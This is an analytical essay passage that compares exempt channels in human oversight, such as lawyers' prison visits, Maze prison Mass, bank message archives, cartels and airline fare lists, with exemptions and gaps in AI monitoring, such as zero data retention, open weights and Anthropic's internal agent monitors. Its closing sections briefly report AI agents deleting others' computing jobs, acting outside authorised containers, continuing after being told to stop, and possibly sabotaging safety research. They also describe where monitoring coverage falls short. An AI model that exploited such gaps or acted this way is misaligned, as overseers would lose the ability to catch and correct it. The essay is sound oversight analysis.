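In a later American case, an exemption rested on promises. Omar Abdel Rahman, a blind Egyptian cleric, was serving a life sentence for his part in plots to bomb and murder. He was a spiritual leader of al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, an armed group in Egypt. In 1997 the US government placed him under Special Administrative Measures (SAMs), restrictions for prisoners who might cause deaths by communicating with people outside.

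*United States v. Sattar* (2009), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, concerned three people who had broken the SAMs and describes how few contacts the measures left Abdel Rahman. He could telephone only his wife and his lawyers. Staff screened his non-legal mail and monitored his non-legal visits, and he could not speak to journalists, even through somebody else. His lawyers could write, telephone and visit with fewer restrictions, provided that they did not pass on what he told them.

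The lawyers also had to promise in writing to obey the restrictions. Lynne Stewart, one of Abdel Rahman's lawyers, signed several such statements. She affirmed under penalty of perjury that she would not use her contact with him to carry messages between him and anyone else, including the media. She also promised to bring translators only for discussing legal matters with him.

Members of al-Gama'a were arguing about a cease-fire that a faction had declared in Egypt in 1997. Rifa'i Taha, a military leader who wanted to end the cease-fire, asked Abdel Rahman for a "powerful word" of support. Taha sent his messages to Ahmed Abdel Sattar in New York, who had been a paralegal at Abdel Rahman's trial and who gave them to the legal team.

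The lawyers did not all respond in the same way.

- In September 1999 Ramsey Clark, a former US attorney general, visited with the team's translator, Mohammed Yousry. They brought a letter from Taha, and Yousry took down a reply in which Abdel Rahman told his followers to review the cease-fire and no longer feel bound by it. Sattar expected Clark to announce this publicly, but Clark declined.
- In February 2000 Abdeen Jabara visited with Yousry. Taha had sent another message, but Jabara would not let Abdel Rahman dictate an answer and also refused to make a public statement.
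- In May 2000 Stewart visited with Yousry, who read out a further message from Taha. They brought Abdel Rahman's replies out with them. On 13 June Stewart told a Reuters reporter in Cairo that he was withdrawing his support for the cease-fire.

Taha kept asking even though he already had a private answer from September 1999, probably because a private answer was not enough. Middle Eastern journalists had doubted whether the views Sattar passed on were Abdel Rahman's, and other members of al-Gama'a could have had the same doubt. A statement to an international news agency from a lawyer who had just seen Abdel Rahman was much more believable. Unlike the private visit alone, it also reached the whole group at once and so became common knowledge.

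The government had obtained a warrant and was videotaping the May meetings without Stewart and Yousry's knowledge. Guards were watching through a window, but the recordings also gave investigators the conversation, much of it in Arabic. The exemption had therefore never been absolute, because a judge could lift it for particular people when the government had enough reason to suspect them.

The recordings helped to convict Stewart, but they did not stop her from passing messages through the exemption. She made her statement to Reuters less than four weeks after the visit, and in July 2001 she again carried messages in and out. Prosecutors did not charge her until April 2002. Investigators may have wanted to learn more about Sattar's contacts, or needed time to translate the tapes and decide whether to prosecute a lawyer.

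How much harm followed is less certain. The appeals judges wrote that several members of al-Gama'a began preparing for violence after Stewart's statements. In October 2000 Sattar and Taha wrote a religious ruling in Abdel Rahman's name that called for the killing of Jews everywhere. The group's military leader in Egypt received it and started preparing an attack, but Egyptian police killed him in a raid before he could carry it out. Appeals judges must describe the facts as favourably as possible to the side that won the trial, so this account probably makes the link between message and violence look as strong as the evidence allows. By then Sattar and Taha could also use Abdel Rahman's authority without consulting him, since they had invented the ruling by imitating his style.

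Stewart argued that she had been representing her client zealously and had defied the SAMs openly, by speaking to a reporter. The judges answered that she had reached Abdel Rahman only by signing promises she did not mean to keep. If she thought the measures prevented a proper defence, she could have refused to sign and challenged them in court.

That answer is convincing about Stewart, who was plainly dishonest. It is less reassuring for other lawyers, because a promise to tell the media nothing also bars a lawyer from reporting that a client is ill. A lawyer who refuses to sign may be unable to visit the client while the courts decide.

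The trial judge had sentenced Sattar to 24 years in prison, Stewart to 28 months and Yousry to 20 months. The Second Circuit upheld all the convictions and told the judge to reconsider Stewart's sentence.

### Mass and visits at the Maze

At the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, the protesting prisoners had less privacy than Abdel Rahman but many more people to work with. Most belonged to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule there. The British government had earlier let such prisoners run their own affairs in open compounds. It put those convicted of offences committed after 1 March 1976 in cells in new buildings called H-Blocks and required them to wear a uniform. Hundreds refused the uniform and wore only blankets.

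Magill's *Inside H Block* reports that one of the prisoners told a reporter they left their cells only for visits and Sunday Mass. A guard stayed within three feet of that prisoner throughout the interview. The prison let some contact continue and could not watch every exchange closely, but it had not promised anyone confidentiality, as it would have to for legal advice.

For about two years the prisoners made little use of this. Most refused their monthly visit because they would have had to wear the uniform, although Magill's *H-Block Hell Hole* reported that some saw relatives "for purposes of communication". According to the sociologist Denis O'Hearn's *Movement Inside and Outside of Prison*, this changed in 1978, when the IRA commander Brendan Hughes arrived and, with Bobby Sands, told the men to start accepting visits. Organisers used Sunday Mass to meet, and visits became the main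 link to the outside.

The prisoners, held in some of the most closely guarded cells in the country, wrote hundreds of letters a week to politicians, journalists and celebrities. Women from Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, coordinated a team of visitors who came twice a day, so Sands could send a question in the morning and have the answer that afternoon. Sands also proposed a campaign with the slogan "Smash H-Block", including posters and an international committee, and supporters outside carried out much of it. The IRA's leaders had given the prisoners little attention until then.

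The same visits had been available earlier, so we can compare the group before and after it began to use them, which is rarely possible with permitted contacts. The comparison suggests that the visits mattered, but two other factors could also explain the difference. Hughes was an unusually capable leader, and the protest became much more dramatic at about the same time. The prisoners stopped washing, and an archbishop who saw the cells compared them to the sewers of Calcutta.

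*Copy of a Letter Found in a Prisoner's Cell 7 December 1978* (1978), held by the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland (PRONI), gives some idea of how organisers used Mass. The writer, evidently a commander, asked a colleague to look around at Mass for somebody better suited to lead one of the wings. The letter also contained rules about who could wash for medical reasons and a request for more written statements about conditions. Mass therefore helped the group replace weak leaders, which would have been hard to do by letter alone. Unlike the trial evidence from Charleston, this letter was written by one organiser to another with no thought of an outside reader.

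In 1981 the prisoners used the same contacts to run a hunger strike for political status. *Ten Men Dead* (Beresford, 1987) prints many of their notes. They usually exchanged notes and supplies at Mass and sent messages out through visits. Prisoners in one block sent out 305 messages in two weeks that March.

Sands stopped eating on 1 March, and three others joined over the next three weeks, one of them from a smaller rival organisation. Because they started at different times, they would not all near death at once. The prisoners and a committee outside agreed that if one died, another would take his place. Sands handed command to Brendan McFarlane and decided in advance who could negotiate, so that the strike would not lose direction when its first leader became too weak. The strike continued after Sands died, and ten men had died by the time it ended.

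The messages also carried political advice. When the member of the British parliament for Fermanagh and South Tyrone died, Sinn Féin's leaders decided to run Sands for the seat. McFarlane wrote to urge them not to withdraw him if another nationalist stood. Sands won by 30,492 votes to 29,046. The secret messages helped the leaders coordinate with the prisoners, but they weren't the reason he won. The idea of running him came from Gerry Adams of Sinn Féin, the prisoners had mixed feelings about it, and the campaigning took place in the open.

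The chaplains carried some messages. Sands trusted one chaplain but thought another might help the government impose a settlement while a striker lay dying. Shortly before the 1981 strike, the IRA's leaders sent a priest with an order for Sands to call off a plan to smash the cell furniture. The leaders opposed a second hunger strike, and Sands wanted to show them that the prisoners were serious, so he ignored the order and told them the priest had never come.

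The authorities kept both Mass and visits but made them more unpleasant. They searched cells while the men were at Mass and strip-searched prisoners going to and from visits. These searches no doubt found some messages, but they also gave the prisoners something to write about, and the campaign presented them to the public as oppression. In the longer run, the dead hunger strikers probably helped the IRA more than any message did. White and Demirel-Pegg, writing in the same book as O'Hearn, credit the strikes of 1980 and 1981 with bringing in a second wave of recruits.

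### What a few carriers could do

None of these groups needed many people to get its instructions through. Abdel Rahman had several lawyers, but only one had to be willing to break her promise. The authorities accused three lawyers of taking part in the Info. At the Maze, hundreds of prisoners produced messages, but a small team of visitors and a few priests could carry many of them. An order to continue a hunger strike fits on a scrap of paper, so one visit can be enough to deliver it. The crowds in Leipzig, by contrast, were effective only if thousands of people came.

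The honesty of most carriers therefore gives an overseer limited protection. Jabara's refusal delayed Taha by three months, until a more willing lawyer visited. Removing a few people can also greatly disrupt coordination, at least for a while. West Germany ended the Info when judges excluded particular lawyers and parliament banned joint defence, while defendants kept the right to advice from other lawyers.

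A carrier who understands a message can also refuse it, change it or vouch for it. Groenewold decided which texts were fit to send, Clark and Stewart had credibility that Sattar lacked, and the priest at the Maze let Sands disobey an order without admitting it.

Each exemption also continued to serve its proper purpose. Groenewold's judges found that most of the work was lawful, and that the accused had a right to a defence even though the public had already condemned them. Abdel Rahman's lawyers were trying to improve the conditions of his imprisonment and have him moved to Egypt. At the Maze, seeing his family comforted Sands, and he and the other prisoners prayed sincerely. An overseer who counted only the smuggled orders would badly underestimate what would be lost by ending these contacts.

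The groups differed most in how well they could have managed without the exemption. Men in the H-Blocks could shout news from wing to wing, often in Irish, so they would probably have kept some discipline without Mass, but they had no good substitute for visits for reaching the public. RAF prisoners managed to strike together again after the Info had gone. Abdel Rahman had the fewest alternatives. He was blind, far from home and cut off from everyone except his wife and his legal team, and the trial judge concluded that the conspirators could not have had his leadership without Stewart and Yousry. A group depends more on an exempt channel when the rest of its communication is tightly monitored.

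## Regulated firms: unrecorded messages and permitted meetings

Prisons normally keep no copy of what a prisoner and a lawyer tell each other, but US law makes banks and brokers keep the messages their staff send and receive about the firm's business. Regulators can demand these messages later, and brokers must keep them for at least three years.

A bank's message archive is the closest human match to software logging. The system automatically copies every message, along with the sender and the time. Nobody reads most of the copies at the time, but an investigator can search them years later. The system captures only what passes through it, so it has no record of messages a banker sends from a private phone.

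### Business talk on private phones

Banks that archive everything on their own systems usually don't monitor employees' personal phones, because those phones also hold messages to spouses and doctors. In return, employees are supposed to keep bank business off them. Many used them for business anyway, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, began fining their employers for these "off-channel" communications.

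The SEC (2026) reports that it has brought 95 such actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, which began in October 2021. Nearly half of that total came from one group of cases in 2022, in which 16 Wall Street firms, including Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, paid a combined $1.1 billion, according to Finance Magnates. Later groups paid less. In August 2024, 26 firms paid a combined total of more than $390 million, and the smallest penalties were well under $1 million.

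In these cases the SEC penalized firms for missing records. It had to show that staff had discussed business in places the firm did not archive, and the firms generally admitted this. It did not have to show that anyone had colluded or cheated a client, so the penalties are not evidence that anyone did. Most of the messages may have been about meeting times and market gossip. A client who texts a banker usually expects a text back, so convenience explains much of the unarchived messaging without any wish to hide it.

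The practice was nonetheless widespread, and the people responsible for stopping it took part. FX News Group's *SEC fines 26 broker-dealers and investment advisers more than $390M* reports the SEC's finding that supervisors and senior managers were among those using unapproved apps. A junior employee whose manager texts about a deal learns that the ban is not taken seriously. A large part of a firm's business talk can therefore move out of the archive without anyone planning it.

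In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the SEC fined another twelve firms a total of $63 million (A-Team Insight, *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses, Totalling $63 Million in Fines*). Under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, the agency now says that the off-channel cases identified no direct harm to investors and were a "misallocation" of its resources. It wants to concentrate on fraud. In its April 2026 statement, the SEC criticised how its previous leaders had enforced the record-keeping rules, but it did not say that firms could stop keeping records.

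Atkins has a point, because $2.3 billion is a lot to charge for violations that nobody has connected to a loss. But the lack of known harm is weaker evidence of harmlessness here than usual, because if a fraud was arranged on a private phone, the missing messages might have been the proof. The SEC argued in 2024 that missing records deprive it of messages it needs in other investigations. The fines also seem to have changed behaviour. Despite Atkins's criticism, Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* credits them with improving firms' record-keeping. The amount of misconduct this prevented can't be estimated, because nobody knows how much there was.

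### Collusion in recorded chat rooms

Between 2007 and 2013, currency traders at competing firms, including some of the same banks, used electronic chat rooms to manipulate exchange rates. This earlier scandal was much worse, and the messages were on record.

They did it around "the fix", a benchmark exchange rate that outside organisations calculate from trading at a set time each day. Pension funds and companies often ask a bank to buy or sell currency for them at the fix, and the bank agrees before anyone knows the rate. If the clients want euros, the bank buys euros in the market and sells them to the clients at the fix, so it makes money if the fix is higher than the average price it paid. It can therefore profit at its clients' expense by pushing the fix up.

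A trader has a better chance of moving the rate if competitors help. The *Final Notice* (2014) to Citibank from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes one attempt. At 12:51 p.m. Citi's trader told traders at other banks that Citi had €200 million to buy at the 1:15 fix. Two of those banks had euros to sell, which would have pushed the rate down, so they found outside buyers before the fix. Two more transferred their buying orders to Citi. After further trades Citi had €542 million to buy, although its clients' orders by then came to only €83 million.

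In the half-minute or so around 1:15, Citi made 73% of the purchases on the platform that it believed determined the rate. The fix was 1.3222 dollars per euro, the price of Citi's last and largest order. Citi made $99,000, or about two hundredths of a cent for each of the €542 million. That is a small sum for a bank, but banks could trade around a fix every day.

Traders used the same chat rooms to share what they knew and settle who would do what. Like the readers of the Red Army Faction's circulars, they knew that the others had seen the same messages. They were also careful about whom they trusted. When one group considered a new member, a Citi trader asked whether he would "protect us like we protect each other".

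According to the Department of Justice's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas*, Citicorp, JPMorgan, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland agreed in May 2015 to plead guilty to conspiring to manipulate the euro–dollar rate. Their traders called themselves "The Cartel". The four banks agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal fines. The fifth bank, UBS, pleaded guilty to rigging interest-rate benchmarks because its conduct in the currency market had broken an earlier agreement with prosecutors over those benchmarks.

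### Why the records did not stop the traders

For years nobody at the banks used the records to catch the traders. Citi had no automated monitoring of communications until July 2011, when it began monitoring chat rooms in London, but the software did not detect the collusion. A month later a client complained that a Citi trader outside London had shared confidential information with a competitor in a chat room. Citi dismissed that trader and reminded the others about confidentiality, but the London traders kept colluding.

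Better software would probably not have been enough, because some of the managers who ran the business knew what was happening or took part. The Swiss regulator, FINMA (2014), found a similar problem at UBS, where supervisors on the trading desk had ignored their monitoring duties and the bank had not acted adequately on whistleblowers' reports. UBS's compliance staff did not detect the conduct until a press article reported possible wrongdoing in the market.

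The messages were also harder to judge than they look in hindsight. Banks sometimes have good reasons to match orders with each other before a fix, and the FCA accepts that this is not always improper. A group of chief dealers chaired by the Bank of England had discussed the practice, including the use of chat rooms for it. A compliance officer who saw a trader reveal the size of an order would have needed to know what the other traders did next.

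The archive was very useful once investigators had a reason to look. FINMA examined thousands of suspicious conversations between traders at several banks. The CFTC (2014), which regulates American derivatives markets, published examples of the chats when it ordered five banks to pay over $1.4 billion.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Aiyer* (2022) shows how such a record is used in a criminal trial. Akshay Aiyer, a currency trader, shared a chat room with traders at three other banks. In November 2010, he and a competitor, Jason Katz, agreed what price each would quote to a customer, so that Aiyer would win the trade while the customer believed they were competing. Katz then wrote that "conspiracies are nice". Aiyer laughed and replied that they probably shouldn't put this on "perma chat".

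Aiyer evidently knew that the system kept the messages but went on using it, most likely because he did not expect anyone to read them. A jury convicted him in 2019 after seeing the chats and hearing Katz and another trader, who had both pleaded guilty, explain what the messages meant.

Prosecutors charged three other traders, Richard Usher, Rohan Ramchandani and Chris Ashton, over the "Cartel" chat room itself, but a Manhattan jury acquitted them despite the records (Pierson, 2018, *London forex traders found not guilty in U.S. rigging case*). Their former employers had pleaded guilty over the same chat room. Even when a log proves what people wrote to each other, a jury still has to decide whether they had agreed to break the law.

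Reading records can stop a plan while it is under way, if the reader understands the plan and wants to stop it. Merely keeping them mostly helps afterwards, and only if something else, such as a press report or a whistleblower, tells investigators where to look. People who know about the archive might behave better, but the traders' example suggests that this effect fades if nobody reads it for years.

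Afterwards, the authorities and the banks made changes beyond monitoring. In January 2013, Citi banned its currency business from using chat rooms shared with other banks, and that October it extended the ban to the rest of its trading division. FINMA ordered UBS to automate at least 95% of its currency trading, so traders had fewer prices to discuss. It also limited bonuses for two years, after finding that they had averaged three times basic salary. These measures made collusion less rewarding whichever channel traders used.

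### The lysine cartel

Trade associations give competitors an accepted reason to meet, so they do not need a chat room to coordinate. Members discuss safety, technical standards and new laws, which antitrust law allows as long as they do not fix prices or divide up customers. Government officials do not normally attend.

In the 1990s the makers of lysine, a feed additive that helps pigs and chickens grow, used permitted meetings as cover for price fixing. This account comes mainly from Kanne (2000), *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, the appeal judgment against two executives of the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). Three Japanese and Korean companies had long dominated the market and periodically fixed prices. When ADM opened a huge plant in 1991, it started a price war that drove lysine down to about 70 cents a pound.

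In June 1992 ADM met two of its Japanese competitors, Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko, in Mexico City, partly to be outside American jurisdiction. They agreed to raise prices, and lysine soon reached $1.05. In October all five producers met in Paris with a fake agenda that listed animal rights and the environment. Kanne writes that they later invented a "fictitious" trade association. Griffin (2000), a Justice Department official, instead described it in a speech as a working group that the companies had created inside a real association of feed-additive makers. On Griffin's account, the cover was better than an invented association, because anyone who checked would have found a respectable organisation.

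The companies found it harder to keep to an agreed price than to meet. By the spring of 1993 the price had fallen again, because each company could gain by secretly selling a little below it. That autumn they agreed how much each would sell. They expected a market of 245,000 tons in 1994, of which Ajinomoto would sell 84,000, ADM 67,000 and the other three companies the rest. Each would telephone its monthly sales to an Ajinomoto executive, and any company that sold more than its share would buy from those that had sold less. This made undercutting no longer profitable, and the new price of $1.20 held in the first months of 1994.

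The trade association probably made the cartel safer and more regular, but the cartel did not depend on it. The first price agreement came before the association, and the two top executives of ADM and Ajinomoto settled the crucial division of sales at a private meeting in California. Griffin gave trade associations more weight, and thought that many cartels could not have worked as they did, "if at all", if company lawyers had examined association meetings closely. For lysine, it is easier to believe that such scrutiny would have changed how the cartel worked than that it would have prevented it. Executives from five companies met repeatedly on three continents over about three years, and somebody might have asked why if they had lacked an innocent explanation.

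### An informer's tapes

The FBI learned of the cartel by accident. Mark Whitacre, the head of ADM's lysine business, was stealing millions from the company. To cover this up, he told his bosses that a Japanese competitor had planted a saboteur in the plant and that someone was offering to sell the saboteur's name for $10 million. ADM's chief executive called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. An agent proposed tapping Whitacre's phone to catch the next demand. Whitacre realised no call would come, so he confessed to the hoax and offered to help the FBI investigate price-fixing.

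Over the next two and a half years Whitacre made between 120 and 130 tapes, and the FBI filmed several meetings. In January 1995 the producers met in Atlanta during a large poultry exhibition, which explained why they were all in town. They arrived at different times to avoid attention and joked that one of the empty chairs was for the FBI. Soon afterwards an FBI agent dressed as a hotel employee knocked on the door to return a briefcase containing a hidden recorder, which Whitacre had left in the restaurant.

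Whitacre was a far less complete source than a bank's archive. He chose what to record, and the FBI never recorded or documented 80 of 114 calls he made to Ajinomoto and Kyowa. He also lied to the agents and went on stealing. But his tapes covered conversations that no routine system would have captured, and the case also drew on testimony from executives at the other companies, one of whom had kept internal reports at home.

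The cartel ended when the FBI raided the offices of ADM and an Ajinomoto subsidiary in 1995. ADM pleaded guilty the next year to fixing the prices of lysine and citric acid and paid a $100 million fine, nearly seven times the previous American antitrust record. Three of its executives went to prison. The economist John Connor, an expert witness in a civil suit against ADM, estimated that American buyers had overpaid for lysine by $155 million to $166 million, according to the Illinois Legal Times.

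The government did not respond by banning trade associations. Griffin urged company lawyers to attend the meetings, ask hard questions, and find out what executives planned to do in their unscheduled time. This is sensible, but Griffin also told a story that shows its limits. A company's chief lawyer once insisted on accompanying an executive to a meeting with a foreign competitor, and followed him to the bathroom. The two executives introduced themselves, exchanged business cards and talked about their families. They had been fixing prices and playing golf together for years, and had staged the introduction to deceive the lawyer.

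A second measure targeted the trust between conspirators. In August 1993 the Justice Department expanded its offer of amnesty to companies that reported a cartel they belonged to. Only the first company to come forward could qualify, along with its cooperating employees, so every member had to worry that another would report first. Applications rose from about one a year before the change to more than one a month by 2000. Such a large rise is hard to explain without the programme, though Griffin had reason to praise it. Unlike supervision of meetings, amnesty could also expose cartels that had moved all their meetings abroad, as several did after the lysine case became public.

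### Airlines that negotiated through published fares

In December 1992 the Justice Department sued eight large U.S. airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which the airlines jointly owned. The company collected fare changes from the airlines, often daily, and sent them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The government alleged that the airlines had used this public list to negotiate prices. Every alleged message was in data that anyone in the industry could read, so the government did not need to find a secret channel.

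A fare on the list could carry a first ticket date, the day it would go on sale. Suppose an airline wanted to raise a $200 fare to $240. If it did so at once and nobody followed, it would lose passengers. Instead it could list the $240 fare with a first ticket date two weeks away. No passenger could buy a ticket at that price yet, so the airline risked little by listing it. If the other airlines listed the same fare for the same day, they would all raise their prices together. If one refused, the first airline could postpone the date or withdraw the fare, and try again.

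The government also alleged that airlines used fare codes and footnotes to link different routes. If a competitor undercut an airline on one route, the airline could cut its own fares on a route the competitor cared about more, and mark its fares on both routes with the same code. The competitor would understand that the airline would end its cut when the competitor ended the first one.

This arrangement solved the airlines' coordination problem well because the list made every proposal common knowledge. Much like the Monday prayers in Leipzig, the list gave the airlines a shared place to coordinate, but without having to meet.

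The airlines denied wrongdoing. They could argue that advance notice helped passengers plan, and that a company may lawfully match its competitors' published prices. American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but companies that merely react to each other have not necessarily made such an agreement. No court decided whether these airlines had, because two settled when the government filed the case and the other six settled in 1994, without admitting guilt.

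The settlement kept the fare list but removed the features that had let airlines negotiate with little risk. Airlines could no longer use first ticket dates to announce future increases or use codes to link fares on different routes. The settlement also restricted advance announcements of when a fare would end. Airlines could still publish the fares they were selling, because passengers and travel agents needed them. An airline that wanted to test a higher price now had to charge it and risk losing customers until other airlines matched it.

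This may not have been enough. The economist Amalia Miller later found that fares fell while the government was investigating and rose again after the settlement. The airlines may have been cautious only while they expected to end up in court, or they may have learned to coordinate through the ordinary fares they could still publish under the settlement.

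## Where the monitoring of AI models has exemptions

American brokers must archive their staff's business messages, but companies that sell access to AI models often promise business customers zero data retention (ZDR), which means they will not store the customer's prompts or the model's responses. Banks, hospitals and law firms want ZDR because their prompts contain account details, patient records and legal advice, which any outside company that keeps a copy could leak.

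### Zero data retention and what it leaves behind

Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes zero data retention (ZDR) terms under which the company doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but those logs exclude the content of customers it has approved for ZDR. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans from ZDR, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR has never applied to consumer ChatGPT.

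Some records survive anyway.

- If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the text for up to two years. It may also keep whatever the law requires.
- Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can later see how the software rated an exchange even if it no longer has the text.
- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because US law obliges it to report them, and staff review them.
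- Features that need storage fall outside the promise. Anthropic keeps large batches of requests for 29 days, for example, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them.

ZDR exempts a conversation from storage and later reading, but Anthropic's classifiers still screen each exchange as it happens.

Checking exchanges one at a time can catch a single dangerous request but may miss a plan spread over many. In an example quoted by Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic therefore ended zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company now keeps these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic expected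 the change to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

Some evidence suggests that the stored text helps catch attacks. According to rud.is (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests. This evidence comes from the company that wanted to keep the data, but the attacks it describes actually happened.

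The rule soon acquired a large exception. On 19 August, OpenAI announced a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's policy. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use even Fable 5.2, released in November, with ZDR for their own internal applications.

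Customers get this exemption partly because they need confidentiality and partly because they have bargaining power, since a bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from OpenAI. Neither company appears to publish what share of its traffic runs under zero data retention (ZDR), so outsiders can't tell whether the exemption covers a small part of business use or most of it.

### Stored text that the company's staff cannot read

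The two new systems keep a record but have software read it. Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks. A customer can keep the transcripts in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of these transcripts for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or work on biological weapons. The software sends any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate.

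OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the flagged conversation. A customer appealing a penalty can choose to show it to them.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI company should ask where the company stores it, for how long, and what it does with it. The new systems are better than ordinary storage on where the data is kept, because the customer can hold it. But they involve more reading than the original ZDR, since software now examines many related conversations together. "Zero retention" is coming to mean that the AI company's staff can't see the text, rather than that nobody stores it.

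Many customers told Anthropic that they needed their own people to review flagged conversations, because the material could include privileged legal documents or confidential financial information. This extends the old exemption for lawyers to the monitoring of AI models. It also makes customers overseers, though they probably know much less than Anthropic about how its models misbehave. No employee of either AI company can compare transcripts from different customers unless those customers agree to share them.

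Anthropic's ordinary 30-day storage gives its staff more access, within limits. By default, nobody at the company can read the conversations. If the software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Few of the historical overseers had to leave such a contact record.

OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, after telling the customer in writing. It may then store the text in encrypted form, which no person reads unless the law requires it. It may instead let its staff read what the classifiers flag, but only to investigate or prevent severe risks. Withdrawing ZDR from one customer resembles the warrant that let investigators film Lynne Stewart's prison visits, except that a judge approved the filming and nobody warned Stewart.

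In some analysis, staff see only summaries of conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see a description of each group above a minimum size. Anthropic uses Clio to learn what people do with Claude and to look for coordinated abuse. Summarising thousands of conversations together protects the privacy of the people in them well and reveals common patterns, but it is a poor way to find out what happened in a single unusual conversation.

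### Models on other people's machines

Sometimes the company that trained a model never holds the record. Businesses can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies there to the most capable models, but the stored text can stay with the cloud provider. Many agents also act on the customer's computers. For example, Anthropic's model may write a command that the customer's software then runs, and the customer is in the best position to know what the command did.

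Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, give up much more of their ability to monitor it. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without sending the developer any prompts. People want this for privacy, lower cost, research, or independence from a foreign supplier. A log exists only if the person running the model keeps one, and that person decides who can read it and how long to keep it. A careful hospital might record everything its model does, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't keep a log.

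This exemption is also very hard to take back, because a developer has no reliable way to recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Anthropic, by contrast, can withdraw ZDR from a customer who misuses it.

### Inside the companies that build the models

AI companies use their own models heavily, sometimes before anyone outside can. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff use for coding and other agentic work and that the company has no plans to release. A misaligned model could do particular harm when used inside an AI company. In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic gave the example of a model that uses its access within an organisation to alter the results of AI safety research.

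The most detailed public figures on how closely a company watches such use come from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a condensed version. As of mid-July, one automated monitor scanned what models wrote, including their reasoning, for most employees, and covered all such traffic from the most common agent software. A second monitor also scanned prompts, but only for a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. Anthropic sampled much of its other traffic at 0.2% or less. After further filtering, researchers read about 50 records a week.

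Anthropic left some non-coding use out of this monitoring but logged most of that use, so an investigator could still review the records, as regulators did with the currency traders' chats. There was no log for the agent that deleted other people's computing jobs, so an investigator could not review its actions this way. When it published the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring still missed some employees and some work on its most sensitive computers.

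Monitoring coverage has grown quickly. According to the newsletter savvymonk, Anthropic earlier reported monitoring at least 10% of prompts in its coding tool for most employees. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to "most other forms" of in-house agent use, but gave no percentage. It plans to log all critical AI development and have AI analyse the logs, a state it calls "eyes on everything", by the time its models can automate much of its research. thezvi thinks Anthropic still has a long way to go.

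An in-house exemption can also spread to people it was never meant for. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters skipped the contractor chats because those were labeled "internal use". The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. Somebody had presumably decided that staff could be trusted without the filters, but the label also exempted a workforce many times the size of the company's own research teams.

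An exchange can also pass through one kind of monitoring while being exempt from another, because monitors check for different things. Anthropic's in-house monitors check for models that deceive users, sabotage their work or weaken the company's security, while its systems for business customers check mainly for people misusing a model. savvymonk reported in early 2026 that the company had almost no monitoring for sabotage by models that outsiders were using. The newer systems may narrow this gap. OpenAI says Private Safety Processing should help it notice an agent that carries on after a user has told it to stop, and Anthropic gives "autonomous misbehavior" as one reason for its own system.

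Outsiders can't judge how well any of this works. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag made-up examples of bad behaviour, but not how often those examples get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged themselves, which is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI's researchers knew of no other AI company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

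Congress has had limited success in finding out more. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of its July incidents. The office said Anthropic had also not answered a question about how often, in the past year, one of its in-house models had acted outside its authorised container, the part of a computer system it was supposed to stay in.

### Agents' notes, messages and reasoning

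An agent that works for days needs to remember what it did earlier, so developers let it keep notes. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer keeps the notes in its own storage and decides who reads them and when to delete them. If the customer has Anthropic run the whole agent, Anthropic stores a full transcript until the customer deletes it, and zero data retention (ZDR) isn't available. If a customer uses OpenAI's feature for saving conversations, OpenAI also stores them until the customer deletes them.

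Notes can therefore outlast the conversation that produced them. A customer with ZDR might have a model write a page of notes on Monday and read them on Thursday. Anthropic would keep neither exchange, but the page would still be on the customer's disk. The customer decides whether a person reads it, and nobody seems to have published figures on how often that happens.

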